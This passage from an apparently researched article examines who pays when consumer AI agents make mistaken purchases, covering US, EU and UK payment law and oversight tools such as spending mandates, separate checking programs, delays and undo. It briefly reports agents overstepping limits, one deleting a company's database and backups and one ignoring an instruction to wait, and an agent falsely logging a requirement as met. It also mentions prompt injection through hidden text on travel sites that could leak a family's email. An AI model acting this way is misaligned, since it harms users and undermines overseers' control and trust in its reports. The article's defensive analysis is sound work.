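Unlike the FTC's test for unfairness, this one doesn't require proof of substantial injury or a comparison of costs and benefits. Whether people can protect themselves is also an explicit part of the test, which makes the research on supervision relevant. A regulator could argue that a bank takes unreasonable advantage of its customers if it makes them monitor an agent, knowing that most people can't do so reliably, and then refuses a refund because they failed.

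A bank would answer that customers can protect themselves by following its advice to keep their passwords private. This is a stronger reply than a provider's argument that nobody has to use an agent, because the bank's account works without one. It is also a better defense of the rule on misread instructions than of the rule on leaks. If federal law protects a customer against a thief, a clause suggesting otherwise may interfere with the customer's understanding of the account. Such interference is abusive even if the customer should not have shared the password.

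California may not have the power to apply this standard to the banks involved. State law long exempted banks and many other licensed companies, and a 2025 bill, SB 825, was meant to clarify when the DFPI can act against otherwise exempt licensees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance's *SB 825* (2025).

The bill may not help the DFPI against Citibank, which has a federal charter rather than a state licence and a federal agency as its main supervisor. States can still enforce some of their laws against such banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank in court under a valid state law, but may not inspect its records as a supervisor would. California's attorney general might therefore be better placed than the DFPI to challenge the clauses.

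### Payments in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it in the way arranged with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer must report the payment without undue delay after noticing it, and within 13 months at most. The customer can normally lose no more than €50. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35.

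The limit doesn't protect customers who were grossly negligent with their security details, and a bank might argue that anyone who gave an agent a password was grossly negligent. But the bank would have to prove it, and a record that somebody used the right password isn't enough by itself. Banks generally can't use their contracts to give consumers less protection than these rules require.

European customers often have to confirm an online payment, for instance in the bank's app. The bank must show them the amount and the recipient, so they would catch an agent that was paying a stranger or spending €1,900. But the family in Madrid would see an airline's name and the price they expected. Once they confirmed, they would have authorised the payment, even though the dates were wrong.

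Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers people who are tricked by a criminal into making certain bank transfers, but it doesn't cover honest misunderstandings. It is unclear whether it would cover someone who was asleep when their agent was tricked.

EU and British consumers can also return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent orders the wrong toaster, the mistake therefore costs the buyer little more than return postage. The rule doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates, which are the purchases where a wrong date is most expensive.

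### Protection that companies offer voluntarily

Card networks and payment services often go further than the law requires, but they wrote most of their rules to deal with thieves and dishonest sellers. Visa's standard dispute categories, for example, cover fraud, processing errors such as a duplicate charge, and goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. PayPal's standard purchase protection also covers missing and wrongly described items, but not an accurately described item that the buyer doesn't want. None of these categories covers a purchase that an agent made because it misunderstood the user's request.

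There is at least one exception. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The value of this protection depends on what counts as "incorrect". If the issuer compares the purchase with a record of the user's instructions, it can easily confirm that an agent bought two tickets instead of one. But if the instruction was "book the new holiday week", the issuer would have the same problem as any other bank, unless it also looked at the school's messages or simply believed the parent.

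Protection may also be limited to agents and payment methods that the company has approved, since these can produce a reliable record. Such a record would help settle disputes over the price or the seller, regardless of who has to pay. KSL notes that Visa is building agent payment systems with spending limits and approval controls.

An issuer that covers misunderstandings has to decide how much to trust its customers. Someone who regrets buying a coat could blame the agent, and the issuer might struggle to disprove the claim. As with other insurance, a small charge for each claim would reduce this problem.

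### Is checking an account easier than watching an agent?

OpenAI requires users to monitor their payment accounts and promptly report errors, which takes far less effort than watching a dot work. At $20 an hour, ten minutes with a monthly statement costs $3.33, compared with about $400 a month for watching 20 tasks a day. Users can choose when to check, and a monthly check falls well within the 60-day deadlines. Real-time alerts, which Kiplinger recommends, make monitoring even easier.

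The duty to check statements is effective against theft. A payment to a stranger appears on the statement, and a customer who reports it in time can usually recover nearly all the money. But an agent makes strange payments harder to spot, because it adds purchases to the statement that the user didn't make personally. Someone who sees $38 charged by an unfamiliar shop has to work out whether a thief or the agent bought something there, which may mean opening the agent's log.

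Checking the account is much less useful when the agent has misunderstood. The family's statement would show the right airline, a price under $1,200 and nothing about April. Even if the parent spotted the mistake there, reporting it would probably achieve nothing, because the bank has no duty to refund an authorised purchase.

The parent would do better to read the airline's confirmation email on the day of the purchase. Reading it takes two minutes, the same as checking the dates in advance, and can save the same $1,140 if the airline allows free cancellation for a day. The parent would then have 24 hours to catch the error and cancel, instead of the 45 seconds between its first visible sign and the payment. They would still have to remember or look up which week the school had finally chosen.

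## Which tools would make the duties possible to perform?

The parent had 45 seconds to stop the agent before it paid, or a day to cancel if the airline allowed it. Providers and researchers have built tools that give users more time or block some mistakes without anyone watching. The table compares these tools against the five conditions that make a duty possible to perform: the user must see the facts, understand them, have time to act, have a control that works, and gain enough to justify the effort.

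| Tool | Duty it serves | Conditions it helps to meet | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Intent verification | Time, control, effort | Facts the agent has not found yet |
| Narrow access | Stopping, in advance | Time, control, effort | Misuse of access that the task needs |
| Spending mandate or one-time card | Stopping, in advance | Time, control, effort | Purchases that fit the rules but not the user's meaning |
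| Approval of consequential actions only | Intent verification | Time, control, effort | Mistakes that the request doesn't show |
| Separate checking program | Monitoring | Time, effort | Mistakes that fit an existing permission |
| Required watching | Monitoring | Seeing, control | Effort, and anything invisible |
| Stop control on any device | Stopping | Control | Noticing the problem |
| Delay | Stopping, intent verification | Time | Whether the user looks |
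| Undo | Stopping, after the fact | Time, control | Sent emails and leaked data |
| Logs and alerts | Monitoring | Seeing, sometimes understanding | Control, unless undo is possible |

### Before the task

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets users read and edit the agent's plan before the agent starts work, a step called co-planning. For example, someone buying museum tickets can tell the agent to use the museums' own websites instead of resellers. At this stage the user has plenty of time and can correct a mistake by changing a line of text.

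Microsoft tested an early version in 2025 with a second AI model playing the user. When this simulated user had extra information about the task, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Unlike a person, however, a simulated user does not get bored. A person may also trust a wrong plan because it sounds sensible. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and found, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes, that involving people in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

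Plan review may also come too early to catch a mistake. The agent might propose to "find the new holiday week, then search for flights" before it opens the mailbox, and that plan is what the parent wants. The wrong dates appear only once the agent has read the school's messages. A second review at that point could show the parent "5 to 11 April, from the draft calendar" before the agent acts on those dates.

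Restricting an agent's access can prevent mistakes even if the user never checks its work. Meta (2026), for example, lets people choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and with read-only access it can't send the wrong message. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, the agent asks by default before it visits a new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter option, available to personal accounts since June, that limits or switches off live web access and some other connections.

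Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", written for developers, helps show when an agent's access is too broad. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The family's agent had all three, since it read incoming email, searched a private mailbox and bought tickets.

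The parent could split the job between two sessions, one that reads the school's messages and reports the dates, and another that buys the flights and has no access to the mailbox. This would make it harder for a prompt injection on a travel site to leak the family's email. The parent would also have to give the dates to the second session, which is a good time to check them.

### Signed permission to spend

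A spending mandate is a recorded, machine-checkable authorisation that says what an agent may buy, from whom and for how much. The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with support from payment companies. In its original form, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent restates the request in plain language and adds rules that software can check, such as a price limit, permitted sellers, an expiry time or a requirement that the item be refundable. The protocol calls this document an intent mandate.
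2. The user reads the mandate and signs it with a digital key on their own device. If anyone changes the document afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent shops within the rules. The seller lists the items and the price in a cart and signs it, which commits the seller to that offer.
4. If the user is present, they check the cart and sign it too, creating a cart mandate. If they are away, the agent can buy under the intent mandate, although the seller can insist that the user come back to confirm.
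5. A payment mandate tells the card network and the card's issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

This process protects well against overspending. If the parent's signed limit is $1,200, an agent that tries to spend $1,900 has no valid authorisation, and everyone involved can prove it. The seller's signature also helps protect against false summaries, because software can compare the rules with the real cart instead of the agent's description of it.

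What the user meant is harder to capture in a signed record. The original format had separate fields for sellers, products, refundability and expiry but apparently none for travel dates, which would have gone into the plain-language description. If that description said "the new holiday week", the software would have to work out which week that was, just as the agent did. If it said "5 to 11 April" and the parent signed without checking, the signed description would be strong evidence against the family.

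One-time cards solve a narrower problem, the reuse of stolen card numbers. When Muse pays through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe, Link creates a card number that can't be used again after that payment. ChatGPT Wallet replaces the card details with a token. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase also requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that users review the items and the total before approving with a face or fingerprint scan.

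The scan proves who approved the purchase but not that they read the dates. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time, so this step may become less common.

A card can also be restricted to one merchant, which would stop an agent from paying a stranger, or to a fixed amount. Users need to know whether they have set a limit or only an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes two settings for developers who pay for its models by use: alerts, which only track spending, and hard limits, which block further requests. Spending can still slightly exceed a hard limit because the limit doesn't take effect instantly. If a consumer's "$200 limit" only sends a message, it won't stop an agent from spending more.

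### While the agent works

People pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them, so several providers now ask only about consequential actions. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before confirming a booking or making a payment, even on a site the user has already allowed. Meta designed Muse to browse freely and stop only at actions that are hard to undo, according to PPC Land. An entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code found three checkout methods, each with an "Allow" or "Deny" choice.

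Approval prompts may need more options than accept and reject. In a study of Magentic-UI, four of the 12 participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. With that option, a parent booking flights could reply "right flights, wrong week", which would correct the agent as well as stop it.

A separate checking program can do some of the monitoring for the user. Meta's Sentinel runs on the same remote computer as Muse but is kept separate from it. When Muse tries to send anything to the internet, Sentinel checks whether the user has already authorised it under a policy, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, Axios reports. OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act and lets users write rules for the dots, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

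Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that a control should be kept separate from the model it controls. This separation matters because an agent can lose or misread its instructions. Summer Yue's instruction to wait disappeared when the software shortened a long conversation. A rule against deleting email would not have been lost if it had been stored in a separate program.

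Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Meta's announcement includes no such figures for Sentinel, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions get through. Sentinel compares actions with permissions, so even a perfect version would probably let the family's agent buy the wrong flights. The parent had given permission to buy flights, and using the draft calendar didn't violate any permissions.

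OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI, and during tasks such as sending email, according to The Decoder. In Operator, an earlier product, the mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

Watch mode would have served the duty to monitor most directly, because the agent could not continue alone. But it could only confirm that somebody was there, and drivers easily satisfy such checks while thinking about something else. It also removed much of the benefit of having an agent. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its instructions for the cloud browser describe an agent that works in the background and do not mention watch mode.

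A stop control should work from whatever device the user has at hand. Willison recorded that Yue could not stop OpenClaw from a phone and had to run to the computer. Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser can ask the agent for a link that lets them take over from a phone or computer, but that request may fail if the agent is malfunctioning.

A safer button would cut off the agent's access. If a user could set a program like Sentinel to refuse all further actions, the agent couldn't send an email or make a payment even if it ignored the message to stop. The button should then show what the agent has finished and what it has left half done, so that the parent knows whether the family still has its old tickets.

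### Delay and undo

A short delay can help a user more than a faster stop button. Checking the date and stopping the agent would have taken about 23 of the 45 seconds, so the parent had to look within the first 22. A parent who glanced at the screen every two minutes had less than a one-in-five chance of looking in time. If the agent showed the finished booking and waited ten minutes before paying, the same parent would look about five times. Gmail already lets people take back an email for up to 30 seconds after they click "Send", and an agent that writes to someone's landlord could wait an hour before sending.

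Designers have to decide what an agent does if the user doesn't respond in time. Buying anyway is more convenient than waiting for an answer, which may mean losing a fare, but it treats silence as consent, even if the user is asleep. A sensible compromise would be to let silence count as consent only for purchases the user can cancel for free.

Undo gives the user even more time, provided the agent can't delete the backups it depends on. Lambert recounts a company founder's report that a coding agent deleted the firm's main database and all its backups with a single command. A consumer's backup of family photos should therefore be kept in an account the agent can't reach. Once someone has read a leaked message, no tool can undo that, so private data has to be protected beforehand by limiting what the agent can access.

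Users also need to know that there is something to undo. A bank's alert would show the parent only the airline and the amount, both of which were correct. The agent's provider could send a more useful alert: "Bought flights for 5 to 11 April. Dates from the school's draft calendar. Free cancellation until 6 pm tomorrow." The parent would then know what to check, why and by when.

### Do better displays help people find mistakes?

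Most agents keep some record of their work. Muse shows an activity log and the permissions the user has approved, and lets users edit what it remembers about them. According to Google, Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of whether people can find mistakes in such records. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

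In the first study, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save money. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items in the basket when there were only two. In six of the aquarium tasks, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

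The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main steps.
- **Citation:** a short explanation with links to the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
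| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was tested on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasised the process most, did worst.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and assumptions into the full log, with links and highlighted screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the ordinary log for four and the new display for four.

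| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the published averages. People recognised the same number of mistakes with either display, and accuracy rose slightly with the new one because they rejected two fewer right answers. They also found mistakes faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right.

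With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The rise in confidence over missed mistakes is one of the clearer results, but even its plausible size ranges from almost nothing to very large. The researchers also prepared the highlights by hand, so an automatic version might do worse. When the agent falsely logged a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick, which may have reassured people.

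By contrast, the best interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, which took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, more than halved the share of bad requests that people approved. The two experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that a display helps more when it shows users evidence from outside the agent's own account.

For the family, the list of assumptions would have been the most useful part. A parent who read "I took the dates from the draft calendar" would have known where to look. A green tick beside "Dates match the school holiday" would have made the mistake harder to spot.

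### The family trip with three rules

Suppose the parent tries again with three rules: spend no more than $1,200, fly out on 12 April and back on 18 April, and buy only refundable tickets. The payment system checks these rules against the airline's own cart.

| Mistake | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the draft calendar and chooses 5 to 11 April | Yes |
| The agent chooses flights for $1,900 | Yes |
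| The agent chooses a non-refundable fare | Yes |
| The parent copies the dates from the draft calendar | No, but the family can get a refund if someone notices in time |
| The agent forgets one of the children | No, and the lower price makes the limit easier to meet |
| The agent chooses the wrong one of a city's two airports | No |
| The agent books a 6 am flight | No |
| The airline refunds only in vouchers | Only if the rule requires cash |
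| The agent cancels the old tickets before it has found new ones | No |
| Hidden text makes the agent forward the family's email | No, because it involves no purchase |

The date rule prevents the original mistake only because the parent has now looked up the school's final notice. The parent still does the work of intent verification, but does so before the task, with no deadline, instead of during a 90-second booking.

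The refund rule can raise the fare. If refundable tickets cost $1,290 instead of $1,140, no ticket meets all three rules, and the agent should stop and ask. The extra $150 would be worth paying only if the family had more than about a 13% chance of cancelling and losing the whole fare. If the agent gets only one booking in a hundred wrong, a prompt alert and a day's free cancellation would be much better value.

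A good approval request would reveal some of the remaining mistakes, such as a missing child or the wrong airport. It would not reveal the leaked email, so guarding against that requires limiting the agent's access or using a separate program to check its actions. A provider could fairly expect the parent to count the passengers, but not to detect the leak.

### A test for supervision duties

Providers could test what users can catch instead of guessing. They could give ordinary people an agent, plant mistakes in its work, and measure how many the people catch and stop before any damage is done. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

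The test conditions matter as much as the planted mistakes. Participants should vary in age, education and experience with technology, and should use the product on their own phones for several weeks while busy with other things. They would agree in advance to have mistakes planted, but would not know when to expect them. The tester would cover any losses but give participants a reason to catch mistakes, such as a bonus that shrinks each time they miss one.

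The planted mistakes should be rare, because people watch less closely when an agent usually works. If the tester planted one in every 50 tasks, 500 people doing 20 tasks each would meet 200 mistakes. If they caught 60%, the true rate would probably lie between 53% and 67%, enough to conclude that users can catch most of them. In the February study, with 13 catches out of 24, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

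The provider would publish the results separately for each type of mistake, along with how often people stopped correct actions and how much time they spent. A single average would hide too much. The user would then bear a loss only if the test had shown that people could catch that type of mistake with the tools provided. With invented results, the rule might work like this:

| Planted mistake | Caught and stopped in time | Who bears the loss |
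|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates, with their source shown in the request | 85% | User |
| Wrong dates, without their source | 45% | Provider |
| Private email sent to a stranger during a background step | 5% | Provider |

The provider would have a strong reason to show the source, because doing so would prevent some losses and shift responsibility for the rest. Current clauses let it shift responsibility without improving the display.

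A pass mark of 50% would fit the idea that a typical user can prevent most of the harm, but up to half of users would then pay for a mistake that many ordinary people miss. A regulator might therefore require 80%, or have the provider share the loss when the result falls between 50% and 80%. The test would also be weak evidence about any individual user. Someone who never opened the request would have a weaker case than someone who read it and missed the mistake, as 15% of participants did, so the agent's record of whether the user opened it would still matter.

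### Would such a test work in practice?

The cost seems manageable for a large provider. Anthropic has already tested 1,053 people on a single kind of dangerous request. If each of the 10,000 tasks took two minutes at $20 an hour, participants' pay would come to about $6,700. Recruiting people, building the test and covering losses would add to that, as would separate samples for each type of mistake. Agents change often, and small companies would find repeated tests harder to afford. A regulator could let them use results from a shared interface, and require a new test only when a provider substantially changes the agent's controls or behaviour.

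A more serious objection is that a provider could game the test by planting obvious mistakes, recruiting expert users or making every request so alarming that people refuse half of them. An independent tester could prevent much of this by choosing the participants, drawing the mistakes from real complaints and keeping them secret until the test. Publishing how often users wrongly stop actions would reveal agents that frighten people into refusing. After the release, the tester could compare the results with refunds and complaints. If a product does well in the test but badly in homes, the test is probably poor.

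The test could also help users learn to notice failures. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had already experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. Providers could let new users practise on a few planted mistakes before they connect a credit card. But the ratings are only opinions about how easy failures are to notice, and practice can't help users see hidden text.

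Some users will object that delays, limits and confirmations spoil the product, and for small purchases they have a good point. If an agent wastes one $15 grocery order in a hundred, refunding every mistake costs an average of 15 cents per order, while a two-minute check takes 67 cents' worth of the user's time, so the provider could skip the check and pay the refunds. For a $1,140 booking, a ten-minute wait does the parent almost no harm unless the fare rises, and users willing to risk a mistaken booking could switch the delay off.

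Many people will never set any limits, and the rules that Yan's participants chose mostly postponed the decision. Lockdown Mode and similar options help only the people who find them, and those people may need them least.

Default settings can protect users who don't set limits themselves. An agent could start with permission to read email but not send it, a modest spending cap and a short delay before non-refundable purchases. It could also take limits from the request itself, so that "under $1,200" becomes a rule that the payment system enforces. But if the defaults are too strict, people may remove every limit after the first blocked purchase. A test of these tools should therefore start with the settings a new user gets and let participants change them as they would at home.
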